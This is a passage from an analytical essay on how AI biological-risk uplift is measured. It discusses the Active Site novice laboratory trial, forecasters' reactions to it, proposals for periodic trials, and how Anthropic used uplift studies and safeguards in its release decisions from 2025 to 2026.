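An old result becomes too low as users gain skill and newer models come out, and METR notes that outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a model more useful. In the Active Site trial, participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. When the trial is used to judge the models of late 2026, the age of its models is probably the largest of these sources of error. The safety classifiers were also off, so participants could get more help with dangerous questions than ordinary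 users, which pushes the measured effect up.

### What forecasters made of the result

The Active Site trial is unusual because researchers recorded what people expected from it and how much its results changed their view of the risk. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came out, the median respondent predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the web and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

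Respondents also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and estimated the chance again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change is modest for such a large surprise, and the trial may not account for all of it, because respondents also saw one another's forecasts. The change also doesn't show how much they revised their estimates of AI's contribution. Novices without AI did only about half as well as expected, which is a reason to lower the estimated risk from novices with or without AI.

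Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%. These estimates are roughly what we would expect if a third of the risk grew in proportion to novices' success rate and the rest, which would include laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, stayed the same. A fivefold uplift would then give 0.7% and a tenfold uplift 1.2%.

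The survey is useful mainly as a record of how informed people translate uplift into risk, since no trial can check its outbreak forecasts. Researchers can, however, test its forecasts of success rates. After seeing the 2025 results, the median respondent expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because Parry and colleagues observe that AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

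### Trials that finish after the release

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, published his own conclusions from it at METR in February 2026. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far less time than such a trial takes. He therefore thinks running one for every release is infeasible, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each testing several models. Companies would rely on benchmarks between trials, and use the trial results to judge how far to trust those benchmarks.

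The present evidence cannot show whether laboratory success rises with benchmark scores. One trial gives a single pairing of the two, and researchers need several. At two trials a year, they would have about four pairings after two years.

Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such a trial is a much bigger obstacle than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. He also writes that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if everyone in the AI arm gets the extra model, but estimating each model's effect separately requires a separate group of participants for each one.

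His proposal requires that the release be meaningfully reversible. If a trial shows that a model on a company's servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Suppose the model adds an expected 0.06 successful attacks a year, and a trial shows this eight months after release. If the company then prevents further misuse, the expected total is 0.04 added attacks. If the weights are public, the model keeps adding 0.06 a year until attackers can get equally good help elsewhere. After five years, the total would be 0.3.

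Companies both tighten and loosen safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests and so reduce false alarms. They still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. But releasing even a hosted model is only partly reversible, because a company cannot take back advice that an attacker has already saved.

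For an open-weight model, the developer has to run the trial before publishing the weights. It could first offer the model on its own servers, run the trial, and publish only if the upper limit of the uplift is acceptable. This would delay publication by months, which would hurt researchers and businesses that depend on open models. Righetti adds that even a hosted model should not wait for the next trial if the possible harm in the meantime is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. A model released just after one trial began would wait six months for the next, then another eight weeks for the laboratory work, and then for the analysis.

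He also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

### How Anthropic acted on a small trial

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a developer can use a trial that is too small to be conclusive. Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 contractors draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

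| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that the risk would stay acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was acceptable, at 2.53, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out a dangerous capability. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards and Sonnet 4 with its standard ones.

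The statistics narrowly support both decisions. If each group had nine people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the reading that gives the narrowest intervals, then the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.8, which includes 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.1 to 2.6, which excludes 2.8. The evidence on Sonnet 4 is a little weaker than this suggests, because Anthropic tested an earlier version that was probably less capable.

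The thresholds are harder to defend. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached 5. Every participant's plan also had at least one critical failure, so every group would have scored zero if Deloitte had counted only plans without critical failures. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

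The decision also rested on evidence from outside the trial. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic associated with a dangerous capability, and 0.72 on the other. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte found substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

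Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes those words in asking whether the evaluations supported the decision. The evaluations support adding safeguards to a model that might be dangerous, provided that the safeguards impose little burden, but they do not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the main safeguard as a filter that blocks a narrow class of harmful information, which most users would seldom encounter.

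### Release decisions in late 2026

By September 2026, a trial like the one for Opus 4 could no longer have much effect on whether Anthropic released a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says it is difficult to determine with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic training to make a known weapon. Anthropic assumes that it could, and applies filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. Where such measures are in place, Anthropic may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Trials could still inform a decision to loosen the safeguards, for instance by comparing novices using the model under the old filters with novices using it under the new ones.

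The open question is whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged this from experts' ratings, exercises in which every participant had the model, and automated tests. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0 out of 4, so a different choice of experts could easily change the result. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Such a comparison can miss gradual change.

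Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days without the model to reproduce the reports by teams using it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, wants Anthropic to say what number would cross the threshold. The 15 days is also a guess, which Anthropic could test by giving a few teams that long to work without a model.

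Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards reduce the chance that an attacker succeeds, and the vetting reduces the number of attackers who have access. A trial of the model without safeguards gives the same uplift estimate for both products, but their marginal risks may be very different.

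### Who should be reassured?

Righetti reads the Active Site result as evidence that AI's biological risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, though he does not think trials should be the only basis for assessing risk. Anyone who goes further and treats the result as a reason to relax about current models must assume that newer models and more practised users would not do much better, that attackers resemble the average participant, and that other routes offer no larger gain.

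People who are not reassured have to make assumptions too. They need a reason to think that AI helps people the trial left out, or helps with steps it didn't test, or that enough people will make an attempt for a small gain to matter. The possibility that the trial failed to detect an effect does not show that there was one.

Suppose both sides accept the same pessimistic reading of the trial, in which AI lets 7 more novices in every 100 complete the core tasks. One side thinks 20 people a year would try, and 1% of those who complete the core tasks would carry out an attack. That gives 0.014 extra attacks a year, or about one every 70 years. The other side thinks 200 would try and 5% of those who complete the tasks would carry out an attack, which gives 0.7 a year. The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from numbers that the trial did not measure.

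How often people succeed without AI can matter as much as the uplift. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign of uplift. It did not find this reassuring, because even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might be a weaker barrier than many believed. The pilot's tasks were basic, and the Active Site trial later found that most novices failed at harder ones. Neither trial found significant uplift, but the pilot was a reason to worry more about novices, and the larger trial was a reason to worry less.

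For untrained people using mid-2025 models, the evidence favors those who are reassured, since a large gain would probably have shown up. Their case is weak for late-2026 models, because nobody has yet repeated the trial with newer models, which avoid some of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants.
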